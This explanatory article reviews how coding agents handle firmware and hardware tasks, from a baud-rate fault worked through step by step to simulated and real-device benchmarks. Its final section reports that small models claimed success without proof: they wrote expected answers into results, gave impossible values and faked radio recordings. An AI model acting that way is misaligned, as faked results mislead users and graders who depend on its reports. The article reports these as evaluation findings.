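# How far coding agents can complete software tasks that need physical or non-software expertise

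## How do these tasks differ from ordinary programming?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly edits files, runs commands and reads the results, and that determines when to stop. Software called a harness gives the model tools, instructions and limits. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known examples of coding agents. People use them mostly for software that runs entirely on general-purpose computers, such as websites, phone apps and cloud services.

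Other software has to suit a physical thing. A thermostat, an insulin pump and a drone each contain a microcontroller, which is a small, cheap computer on one chip. Firmware is the software that runs directly on that chip and controls the device's hardware. Engineers also describe circuit boards and machine parts in computer files before they are made, and write the programs that run factory and laboratory equipment. This work takes some electronics, mechanics or process engineering as well as programming. Engineers already give parts of it to general coding agents. *The Tireless Intern* (O'Flynn, 2026) describes using Codex and Claude Code for jobs that ranged from generating firmware to testing it for particular hardware.

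### The ordinary loop

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax and its owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds and edits the function that computes the tax, then runs the shop's tests. One test fails, and the output lists the file, the line number, and the expected and actual amounts. The agent edits the code again and reruns the tests, which takes perhaps a minute. If an edit makes things worse, one command restores the old version.

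Trial and error works so well in ordinary programming because nearly everything that decides success is text on the machine where the agent is running. The error message usually points close to the cause, and a wrong guess does almost no harm, so the agent can make many of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models could finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with stronger reasoning and tool use.

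Automatic checks help in training too. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success. This requires an easy way to tell success from failure, which software tests provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

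### The software baseline

A standard measure of how far agents can get in ordinary programming is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and takes the point where the curve crosses 50% as the horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human.

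METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays from the news outlet The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a task length of around 110 minutes for o3, then one of OpenAI's best models.

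The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon, one working week, could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for a model barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are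 tenfold increases.

For physical work, the kind of task matters more than any of this. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with success criteria that a program can score. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within METR's suite, failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, and length alone did not explain the difference.

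Model performance falls quickly on tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal relays a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolation from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. This is one investor's calculation, reported second-hand, but it covers ordinary office and programming work that involves no hardware. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model can complete a week-long job on a circuit board.

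### The device loop

A small temperature logger consists of a microcontroller, a sensor and a cable that carries the readings to a laptop. An agent or engineer programming it has to go through more steps in each development cycle than one programming the online shop.

The work begins with the datasheet, the manufacturer's document on how a component behaves and must be connected. Much of a microcontroller's datasheet describes registers, small memory cells whose bits switch parts of the chip on and off or set their speed. But the datasheet covers only the chip, and the logger also depends on which pin is wired to the sensor and which crystal sets the clock. Those facts may be in another file, but sometimes they can be found only by looking at the board.

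The agent then writes the firmware, which for a logger mostly means putting the right values into the right registers, and compiles it into instructions that the chip can run. A compiler catches many mistakes in ordinary programs, but an eight-bit register can hold any number from 0 to 255, so firmware with a wrong value can still compile. The compiler also has no information about the wiring, so firmware that reads the sensor on pin 5 compiles without errors even if the sensor is on pin 6.

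The next step is flashing, which means writing the compiled firmware into the device's memory, usually over a cable. The program then runs on the device instead of the agent's own computer, and its effects are physical, such as a voltage, a movement or a change in temperature. A person or an instrument has to convert these effects into text or an image before a language model can use them. Usually the firmware itself sends lines of text, called a serial log, to the laptop. Engineers add a logic analyser, which records the ones and zeros on a few wires, or an oscilloscope, which plots a voltage over time.

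Each of these channels leaves out most of what happened. A log contains only what the programmer thought to print. It will be empty if the firmware crashes before opening the serial link, but also if the cable is loose, the supply voltage has dropped or somebody soldered the wrong pin. An agent with no instruments may get only a sentence from its user saying that the device doesn't work. To repair the fault, it then has to choose among explanations it can't tell apart, some of which involve causes outside any file it can edit.

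Temboo's *Programming the Physical World with Coding Agents* describes much the same loop, with problems such as a sensor that gives readings only intermittently, a wireless connection that keeps dropping, and code that compiles but misbehaves on the hardware. Temboo is building an agent for this market, so it has a reason to make the difference from ordinary programming sound large, but the problems it lists are common.

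### A serial link that compiles and fails

A few lines of arithmetic can explain the whole fault in the logger's cable. This type of serial link sends bits one at a time down a wire, with no second wire to carry a clock signal, so the two ends must agree on a speed beforehand. Each character travels in a ten-bit frame made up of a start bit, eight data bits and a stop bit. The receiver waits for the start bit, then uses its own clock to read each following bit near its middle.

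The laptop expects 115,200 bits per second, a common choice. The logger's chip runs at 8 MHz, samples each bit 16 times, and makes its link speed by dividing its clock:

speed = clock ÷ (16 × divisor)

For a link speed (or "baud rate") of 115,200 bits per second, the divisor should be 8,000,000 ÷ (16 × 115,200), or 4.34, but the hardware can divide only by whole numbers. The best available choice is 4, which runs the link at 125,000 bits per second, or 8.5% too fast, since dividing by 5 would give 100,000, which is 13% too slow. Microchip, which makes the chip, lists the same 8.5% error for this case in *24.12 Examples of Baud Rate Setting*.

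An error of 8.5% is too large because it accumulates through the frame. Each bit from the logger lasts 8.00 microseconds, but the laptop is timed for 8.68. By the end of the ten bits, the logger is 6.8 microseconds ahead, about 0.8 of a bit, and a receiver that reads in the middle of each bit can tolerate being out by only half a bit. The laptop reads the first five data bits correctly, though the fifth only just. When it should read the sixth, the seventh is already on the wire, so it records the seventh as the sixth, the eighth as the seventh, and the stop bit as the eighth. A capital A, which is 01000001 in binary, arrives as 10100001, an upside-down exclamation mark in the common Latin-1 character set. If the wire then stays idle, the laptop reads the idle level as a valid stop bit and reports no error. Microchip's *24.8.3 Asynchronous Operational Range* gives the maximum error a receiver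 in this mode can tolerate as about 4.5% in either direction, and recommends staying within 2%.

The source code has no error in the usual sense. It compiles, and a test of the divisor calculation would pass because 4 is the nearest whole number. A test that connected the chip's output to its own input would also pass, because the chip sends and receives at the same wrong speed. Two identical loggers could communicate for the same reason. The fault appears only when the chip, using this crystal, communicates with the laptop.

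There are several ways out, and they differ in who can carry them out.

| Clock | Samples per bit | Exact divisor | Divisor used | Actual speed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MHz | 16 | 4.34 | 4 | 125,000 | 8.5% fast |
| 8 MHz | 8 | 8.68 | 9 | 111,111 | 3.5% slow |
| 7.3728 MHz | 16 | 4.00 | 4 | 115,200 | none |

An agent can switch the chip to eight samples per bit by changing one setting. The text on the laptop will probably come out clean, and the agent will probably stop there. But Microchip puts the limit on timing error for a receiver in that mode at about 4% and recommends staying within 1.5%. A resonator, a cheaper part that some boards use instead of a crystal, can be more than 2% off by itself, so a logger built with one might work on the bench and fail in a hot attic. Lowering both ends to 38,400 bits per second reduces the error to 0.2%, provided that somebody controls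 the other end. The clean repair at full speed is to solder in a different crystal. In *Error in uart*, a thread on an electronics forum, a contributor answering engr_david_ee recommended a 7.3728 MHz crystal for this purpose and said an 8 MHz one could not communicate reliably at 115,200. That goes a little further than Microchip's figures do, but it is a sensible rule for a product.

### Testing without the device, and building a new one

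A simulator is a program that imitates a device or physical process so that people can test software without the real thing, and a good one can catch a serial fault. On the forum of the circuit simulator SimulIDE, a user reported trouble with a 115,200-baud serial link on a simulated 16 MHz chip. In *UART 115200 with serial terminal*, arcachofo (2024) traced the problem to the formula in the code. The register holds the divisor minus one, which the formula calculated as 7.68, and the program truncated this to 7 instead of rounding it to 8. The resulting speed was again 125,000 baud, but this time the cause was an ordinary programming mistake, and one edit would reduce the error to 3.5%. The simulator exposed the mistake because it models the timing of each bit, whereas a simpler one that passed whole characters from chip to screen would have shown perfect text.

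Testing with hardware in the loop means running the software on the real device and feeding measurements back to whoever is writing the code. For the logger, this could require only a cable and a script that flashes the chip and saves the output.

If the agent also designs the logger's board, the work starts with a schematic, a diagram of a circuit's components and their connections. The next step is layout, which means placing the components on the board and routing the copper between them. After a factory has made the board, the last step is bring-up, when the new device is powered, tested and debugged for the first time. Correcting a wrong crystal takes a few keystrokes in the schematic, but at bring-up it takes an hour with a soldering iron, or ordering a new board and waiting days or weeks if the replacement does not fit the copper.

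### Four things an agent may lack

When an agent fails at a job like this, people tend to say that it "doesn't understand hardware", which can refer to at least four different gaps, any of which could affect the logger.

The agent may lack access to the device. In one case, an agent wrote the firmware and the laptop displayed an upside-down exclamation mark, but that output never reached the agent. A cable and permission to use it would fix this problem.

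An agent may lack knowledge of the device. Microchip's table rules out the bad setting, so an agent that has the table and the crystal's frequency can avoid the mistake without a test. Tacit knowledge, such as a technician's sense of which connector on a board tends to work loose, is harder to hand over because nobody has written it down or nobody fully could.

Models also have less training data for these tasks. Temboo says most training data concerns apps, websites and the like. A model may have read hundreds of forum posts about 115,200 baud and 8 MHz crystals but none about a chip released last month. Giving the model the new chip's datasheet supplies the missing knowledge, but the model still has had no practice with the chip.

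Finally, feedback may be slow even when the agent has full access. The garbled letter appears seconds after flashing, but a resonator's drift with heat appears only after the box has warmed, and a mistake in the copper only after the factory has delivered. An agent that could try fifty repairs an hour on the online shop might get one try a week on the slower tasks. Slow feedback also hinders training because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm.

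The four shortages lead to different predictions. If the main obstacle is access to hardware, the same model should do much better once someone connects a board. If it is a lack of knowledge, a page of expert advice should help nearly as much as the board. If it is a shortage of training data, the agent should do poorly on rare chips and languages even when it has the manual. If it is slow feedback, products should still ship at about the old pace even if agents write firmware in a tenth of the time. Later sections cover these predictions one by one, starting with agents that have no device and work against a simulator.

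## How well do agents write device software tested in simulation?

Simulators let researchers grade thousands of firmware programs without wiring a board or risking physical damage when the code is wrong. In early 2025 the best models solved about half of a set of simple simulated exercises. By November 2026 the best models solved nearly all of a larger and more varied set. When an agent with good simulation tools fails, it has usually tested its firmware too narrowly or misread the results.

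### EmbedBench, the 2025 starting point

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbedBench, first posted in June 2025. It has 126 small exercises, such as making a digit display go up by three with each button press. They use nine kinds of component and three boards (an Arduino, an ESP32 and a Raspberry Pi Pico). The researchers ran each model's code in Wokwi, a browser-based simulator, while a script pressed virtual buttons and checked which lights came on. A model solved an exercise only if its code passed every check.

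The ten models had one attempt per exercise and could not run anything, so this tested models rather than agents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the Arduino, solving 55.6% of exercises when given the correct schematic and 50.0% when it also had to design the wiring. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.4% in both cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 47.6% with the schematic and 38.9% without it. Alibaba's QwQ did better without the schematic (50.0%) than with it (39.7%), apparently because it chose wiring that was easier to reason about.

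The models did worst at moving a working Arduino program to the ESP32 using ESP-IDF, the chip maker's programming framework. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most of these tasks, 29.4%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 21.4%, and seven of the ten models solved 4% or less. They did much better at moving the same programs to MicroPython, a small version of Python, on the Pico, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 73.8%. Many of the ESP-IDF programs didn't compile, often because they used functions missing from the version that the prompt specified. Xu and colleagues then showed DeepSeek-R1 the compiler's error messages and let it try once more. Programs with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4, but working programs rose only from 27 to 35, because most of the programs that now compiled still did the wrong thing.

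Many of the other mistakes came from mishandling small details about parts. A button's metal contacts bounce as they close, so one press can look like several unless the firmware filters out the extras. Poor filtering caused about 40% of the errors on button exercises. On exercises with a digit display, DeepSeek-V3 included the standard table of digit codes in 42 of 45 programs but adapted it to the circuit's type of display in only seven, and three programs solved the exercise.

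EmbedBench could not test fast behaviour because its script controlled Wokwi over a network. Every state had to last at least two seconds to allow for network delays, so an error of a few milliseconds would go unnoticed.

### A tank, a pump and a misleading test

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on the whole development loop. The agent writes firmware for an ESP32, which runs in QEMU, an emulator that carries out the chip's instructions on a different computer. A second program simulates a tank or vessel. It sends the firmware lines of text such as "SENSE LEVEL 25" and reads back commands such as "ACT PUMP ON". The commands change the next readings, as they would in a real tank.

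The agent starts from a plain-English brief. It can write code and tests, build the firmware and run it, and it decides when to submit. Hidden tests that the researchers derived from the same brief then determine whether it passes.

In the easiest task, a tank has one level sensor and one pump. The pump must turn on when the level is below 30, turn off when it is above 80, and stay as it was in between. It must also turn off if a message is garbled or the latest reading is more than 1,000 milliseconds old, because a pump that keeps running after its sensor fails could flood the room.

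Suppose an agent writes a controller with a single rule, "on below 30, otherwise off", and the controller acts only when a message arrives. The agent also writes two tests, one checking that a level of 25 turns the pump on and the other that 85 turns it off. Both pass, but the controller is wrong at two points in the following sequence:

| Time | Sensor message | Correct pump state | One-rule controller |
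|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | level 25 | on | on |
| 500 ms | level 50 | on | **off** |
| 1,000 ms | level 85 | off | off |
| 1,500 ms | level 50 | off | off |
| 2,000 ms | level 25 | on | on |
| 3,100 ms | none since 2,000 ms | off | **on** |

With this controller, the pump would switch on and off around a level of 30, and the tank would never fill. If the sensor failed while the pump was on, the pump would keep running.

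More tests don't necessarily help. If the agent tests the middle band by going from 85 down to 50, a faulty controller can pass because the pump should be off there anyway. To catch the fault, the agent has to approach the band from below. The timeout is just as easy to test badly. The simulator can also send a sensor-fault message, and a controller that switches off when it receives one passes any test that uses that message. Only a test that sends nothing for more than a second exposes a fault in the timeout.

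García-Carrasco and colleagues call these misleading passes "false greens", after the green mark that testing software shows when a test passes. They warn of the same two omissions in this task, and their hidden tests check both the hold and the timeout.

The other four tasks are progressively harder. A heated chamber responds slowly, so its controller must switch the heater off early if the temperature is between 50 and 52 degrees and already rising. A pressure vessel has separate pressure and door sensors, either of which can stop sending readings, and its compressor must never run while the vent is open. A mixing tank combines level and temperature control. In the hardest task, a filter tank's controller waits for three readings of clear water, lets the tank settle for at least 400 milliseconds, drains it, and starts again if something disturbs the water partway through.

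### Results under four kinds of feedback

The team tested two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-mini, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They ran the Qwen models in compressed form on a single graphics card, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each model tried each task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 420 runs. Each run had a one-hour limit.

In the main condition, agents could test their own work but got no feedback from the hidden tests. In the most restrictive condition, they had one submission and no testing tools. The other two conditions let them resubmit. One gave only a pass or fail verdict each time, and the other gave a detailed report of what went wrong. The table gives passes out of 15.

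| Model | One try, no testing tools | Own tests (main condition) | Pass/fail verdicts | Detailed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving agents tools to test their own work made almost no difference. Across all seven models, they passed 37 of 105 runs without the tools and 39 with them. The total rose to 48 when agents received pass/fail verdicts and to 56 when they received detailed reports, though agents in those conditions could also resubmit. The 35B Qwen model went from 4 passes to 10 with detailed reports, so it could often repair faults it had not found by itself.

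In the main condition, gpt-5.4 failed only once, on the filter tank, which no other model ever solved in that condition. The 27B Qwen model performed about as well as gpt-5.4-mini but used nearly seven times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The rules of the main condition allowed a single submission, yet the reported average number of submissions is above one for most models and reaches 12.7 for the 4B model. This discrepancy does not affect the top score, because gpt-5.4 averaged 1.0.

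The weaker models most often failed before the simulated vessel was involved, because their code did not build or failed hidden unit tests of its logic. On the mixing tank, failures more often appeared only once the firmware was controlling the simulated process, and gpt-5.4-mini consistently failed this way. The 2B Qwen model passed nothing and submitted nothing in most runs, although it averaged about 55 million tokens per run, far more than any larger Qwen model.

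Models also get the order of events wrong in code that doesn't involve a simulated device. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on state machines, which are programs that move between named states, as the filter tank's controller does. Of the 50 faulty outputs the researchers examined, 32% checked a condition at the wrong point. In one, a device should have reset itself to factory settings if its connection timer ran out on first use, but the generated code moved it into the "disconnected" state before checking whether this was the first connection. However, the researchers scored state-machine code by its resemblance to a reference program, so the scores are a weak guide to how much of the code would work.

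### What 15 runs can distinguish

Fifteen runs are enough to separate gpt-5.4 from a model that never passes, but not to rank the models in the middle. In the main condition, gpt-5.4 passed 14 times (95% confidence interval 70% to 99%), the 27B Qwen model nine times (36% to 80%), and gpt-5.4-mini eight times (30% to 75%). Each interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. The last two overlap almost completely, so one extra pass doesn't show that Qwen is better.

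García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that an experiment of this size would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about 44 to 49 percentage points, assuming the weaker model's true pass rate was between 10% and 50%. In this experiment, gpt-5.4 leads gpt-5.4-mini by 40 points. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a 3.5% chance of a gap at least that large, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The chance is 8% for the gap between gpt-5.4 and the 27B Qwen model, so most researchers would not count that gap as a clear difference.

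Even those figures are too generous, because the 15 runs are not independent. A model that misunderstands the filter tank once will probably do so again, so three attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. The benchmark has only five tasks, all control problems. gpt-5.4's lead is firmer across all four conditions combined, with 56 passes out of 60 against 41 for gpt-5.4-mini and 38 for the 27B Qwen model, but the extra runs add no new kinds of problem.

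### Newer models and a larger test

OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 when those results appeared. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 598 tasks in November 2026. The tasks come from 117 specifications, most of which the team adapted to six combinations of chip and programming framework. They cover 41 simulated parts, such as sensors, displays and motors, and some tasks use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Emulators run the same compiled file that an engineer would flash onto a board, and a circuit simulator calculates the voltages.

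Each model worked at three levels of access. At the lowest, it had only a compiler. At the next, it could run its firmware and read the serial log. At the highest, it could also change sensor values, press buttons and inspect parts while the firmware ran.

One task shows why the highest level matters. The firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but the agent set a wrong bit and the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The code compiled, and the log showed an ultraviolet reading of zero, which a working sensor would also give indoors. The agent found and fixed the bug after it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero.

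Across all models, 99.7% of programs compiled when agents had only a compiler, but only 79.9% of tasks passed. Adding the serial log raised the pass rate to just 80.8%, because agents broke nearly as many working programs as they repaired. Full interaction raised it to 89.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, passing about 93% of tasks with only a compiler and 98.2% with full interaction, at an average cost of about three cents per task. On the ESP-IDF tasks, it passed 91% with only a compiler and 98% with full interaction. These figures aren't directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 29.4% in EmbedBench, which used different exercises and gave models a single attempt, but ESP-IDF is clearly no longer the obstacle it was for the best models.

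Weaker models gained the most from interacting with a simulated device. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which had the lowest score with a compiler alone, improved by about 15 points with full interaction, while GPT-6.1 Sol improved by about five. With full interaction, the small GPT-6 Luna solved 89.0% of tasks for about a quarter of a cent each, roughly matching the score of the much more expensive Grok 4.6 with only a compiler. Even with full interaction, Nemotron reached only 58% on Zephyr, an operating system for small devices.

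Zhao and colleagues also classified the 501 failures that remained with full interaction, leaving out those caused by the test set-up. In almost all of them, the agent had run the simulator and varied the inputs. In 43%, it overlooked a bug that was already visible in its own output. In another 35%, it tried only normal inputs and never tested the case that failed, which is the same problem as the tank's false greens, seen here on a much larger set of tasks.

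GPT-6.1 Sol's first place warrants some caution because Zhao and colleagues used the same model to write the simulated parts, the tasks and the hidden tests. If it misread a datasheet while writing a task, it could make the same mistake while solving the task, and the wrong solution would pass. This is less likely because other models reviewed the tasks and tried to solve them, and people ran reference programs on real boards.

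Scores also vary a great deal between benchmarks. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), which used simulators mainly to produce training data, also reported results for EmbedCGen, another set of firmware problems. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, solved 90.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 79.0%. The 27B Qwen model solved only 9.6%, although it passed 60% of its runs in García-Carrasco and colleagues' main condition. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to have one explanation, but a model's score on one set of simulated tasks is evidently a poor predictor of its score on another.

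### What simulated grading leaves out

Zhao and colleagues checked their simulator by flashing 60 of the agents' programs onto real boards. The results matched the simulation for 59, and all 30 programs that had passed in simulation also worked on the board. This is good evidence for the simulator, although 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. A person had correctly wired each circuit beforehand, so the check covered only the firmware.

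A simulator wires the circuit exactly as the circuit file describes, so there are no loose jumpers or accidentally swapped pins. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave out the pins altogether, because their firmware exchanges text with the tank instead of reading a voltage from a sensor. The text travels over a network socket, so a baud-rate error like the temperature logger's would probably do no harm.

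The simulations also leave out electrical noise. On a real board, a motor starting nearby can disturb a sensor reading or briefly pull down the supply voltage. In the simulated tanks and vessels, the same commands always produce the same readings. This makes the comparison between models fair, but an agent never has to decide whether a strange value is a fault or a passing disturbance. Benchmarks on real boards, such as LoopHIL, can include such problems.

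Timing in simulation is only approximate. According to QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*, the emulator does not reproduce how long an instruction takes on real hardware. It can run firmware in a repeatable order, which is enough to check a one-second timeout but not to show that a fast control loop finishes in time on the chip.

Simulators also cover only part of each chip. The version of QEMU described in *QEMU Emulator*, by the ESP32's maker Espressif, simulates the chip's processor, memory and "several peripherals". Wokwi's list of simulated ESP32 features has no tick for Bluetooth or for the watchdog, a timer that restarts a chip when its program hangs. Firmware that doesn't reset this timer could therefore run normally in Wokwi but keep restarting on a real device. Espressif's *using wokwi with nuttx* (2024) advises against taking a simulated project into the field without testing it.

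Finally, a simulated part behaves as its datasheet describes, while a real one may be faulty or a clone. The one mismatch in Zhao and colleagues' check involved a compass chip that, according to its datasheet, does not update its readings until the firmware has read all three axes. GPT-6 Luna's program read only two, so the heading froze in simulation. It worked on the real board because that board had a compatible clone that updates regardless. The simulator had matched the datasheet, so a company that tested only on that board could have shipped firmware that fails with the genuine chip.

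## What changes when agents can test on real devices?

The two most detailed experiments of 2026 on real devices both vary how easily an agent can use the device and how much it learns from each test. Better tools and fuller feedback helped most models, but the strongest model in one experiment managed without them. Neither experiment includes agents with no device, so the results don't fully measure how much access to hardware helps.

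In early work, a person relayed the device's behaviour to the model, as in a 2024 study by Englhardt and colleagues cited in *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026). Later systems flashed boards themselves, but their checks were often weak. AutoEmbed, for instance, searched the serial log for messages that a language model had put into the code, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Such a message proves only that the relevant code ran (Espressif, *lecture 4*), so firmware can print "LED on" while the LED stays dark.

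### A radio link as a test

In October 2026, Shah and colleagues published LoopHIL, a harness that connects an agent to a bench of radio equipment. Radio is a demanding test because no single device can confirm that a link works. The transmitter and receiver have to agree on frequency, power, timing and packet format, and an error in any of these can stop data from getting through even while both devices run normally.

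The bench has two software-defined radios, whose signals are controlled by a computer. One transmits a steady wave called a carrier. The other receives signals and also works as a spectrum analyser, measuring the power received at each frequency. A low-power tag built around an MSP430 microcontroller sits between them. The bench also has an ordinary commercial receiver (a CC1310), a logic analyser on the tag's output pin, and a power meter on the tag's power supply.

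The tag uses backscatter, so it sends data by switching how its antenna reflects a radio wave from another source, called the carrier, instead of producing its own. Switching 100,000 times a second under a 915 MHz carrier produces weak copies of the carrier, called sidebands, at 914.9 and 915.1 MHz. The tag encodes data by changing these sidebands, so it can't transmit without a carrier, however good its firmware is.

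In the hardest task, the tag switches at either 800 kHz or 1 MHz, depending on the bit it is sending. Its clock runs at 16 MHz, so one cycle takes 20 clock ticks at 800 kHz and 16 at 1 MHz. If the timer counts one tick too many per cycle, 800 kHz becomes 762 kHz, an error of almost 5%. According to Shah and colleagues, an error of half a percent is enough for the receiver to reject the packets.

### Measurements and a ladder of checks

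Language models handle long lists of numbers badly, so LoopHIL's instruments return measured features instead of raw samples. For a radio signal, these include the carrier's frequency, its strength relative to the noise, the positions of the sidebands and the number of wrong bits. The logic analyser returns the pin's switching frequency and bit rate. Agents can also analyse saved recordings with their own Python scripts, but the scripts run in a sandbox with no connection to the equipment.

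Before testing, the agent turns the user's request into a specification of frequencies, power, bit rate and packet format. LoopHIL locks this specification, and each task sets a minimum standard, so the agent can't make its own test easier later.

LoopHIL then runs a series of checks, which Shah and colleagues call a verification ladder. It takes its own measurements and stops at the first failure. The result includes the device or layer at fault (such as the carrier, the tag's firmware or the receiver), the measured values and a suggested fix.

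Suppose the tag should switch at 100 kHz under a 915 MHz carrier, but the upper sideband appears at 915.1025 MHz instead of 915.1000. An agent that looks only at the sideband would conclude that the tag is 2.5 kHz too fast, an error of 2.5%. If the carrier is actually at 915.0020 MHz, however, most of that error comes from the transmitter:

tag's switching frequency = 915.1025 − 915.0020 MHz = 100.5 kHz

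clock error = 100.5 ÷ 100 − 1 = 0.5%

This is why the ladder measures sidebands relative to the carrier. The logic analyser can narrow down the fault further. If the tag's pin switches correctly but the sidebands are missing, the agent should check the antenna switch or the radio. If the pin switches incorrectly, the fault is in the firmware.

### Results on four tasks

Six models attempted each of four tasks once with LoopHIL and once without it. In both conditions, the agents had the same prompt and connected hardware, and no web access. Without LoopHIL, each model worked in its maker's own coding agent, with a command line and file tools. With it, each model worked only through LoopHIL's tools and could read short notes of expert advice. The table shows how many of the six models completed each task.

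| Task | Result required | Without LoopHIL | With LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A steady wave at the requested frequency and power | 4 | 5 |
| Direct link | 100 packets from one software radio to the other | 5 | 5 |
| Backscatter | 100 packets from the tag to a software radio | 3 | 4 |
| Backscatter to a commercial receiver | 500 packets from the tag that the CC1310 accepts | 1 | 5 |
| All runs | | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

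The rise from 54% to 79% measures the combined effect of LoopHIL's tools, checks and notes. The paper's summary attributes it to having hardware in the loop, but every agent had the hardware. Without the tools, checks or notes, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all four tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed three.

Four of the six additional successes came on the hardest task. Without LoopHIL, an agent had to work out the CC1310's settings and a compatible packet format from memory because it couldn't look them up online. LoopHIL supplied tools that set up the receiver, built the packets and calculated timer values. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the knowledge built into these tools, or from the work they saved the agent, rather than from testing on real devices. IoT-SkillsBench is better evidence of how much expert knowledge helps, because it tested written expert advice more directly.

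Every model that completed a task without LoopHIL also completed it with LoopHIL. Six results changed, all from failure to success. If LoopHIL made no difference, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of an overall benefit, but with a single run per task, the results are weak evidence about any one model. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, failed to produce a simple carrier with LoopHIL but completed the hardest task.

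When a model succeeded both with and without LoopHIL, LoopHIL typically halved the time and the number of tokens written. The cost fell by a factor of only 1.2, because tool descriptions and expert notes made every request longer. Claude Opus 5.5 was slower with LoopHIL on the hardest task. It met the requirements early and then spent about 20 more minutes improving the link.

### Success without a measurement

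An unsupported claim is an agent's report of success that an independent measurement does not confirm. Shah and colleagues looked for these by decoding each agent's recording with separate software and checking that the radio had made the recording. On the hardest task, they also compared the agent's log with the CC1310's output.

| Model | Tasks completed without / with LoopHIL | Unsupported claims without / with LoopHIL |
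|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 3 |

All 11 unsupported claims came from the two small models. Some runs wrote the expected answer into the results, some gave a value that no measurement could produce, and others generated the "recording" in software. A grader that accepted these files would have given Claude Haiku 4.5 four out of four in both conditions, the same score as Claude Opus 5.5. It would also have counted 20 successes without LoopHIL and 23 with it, which would have halved the apparent improvement.

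The small models made fewer such claims with LoopHIL but still completed only three of their eight runs. They often repeated the same failure even though the ladder could identify the faulty layer.

### More instruments and a second goal

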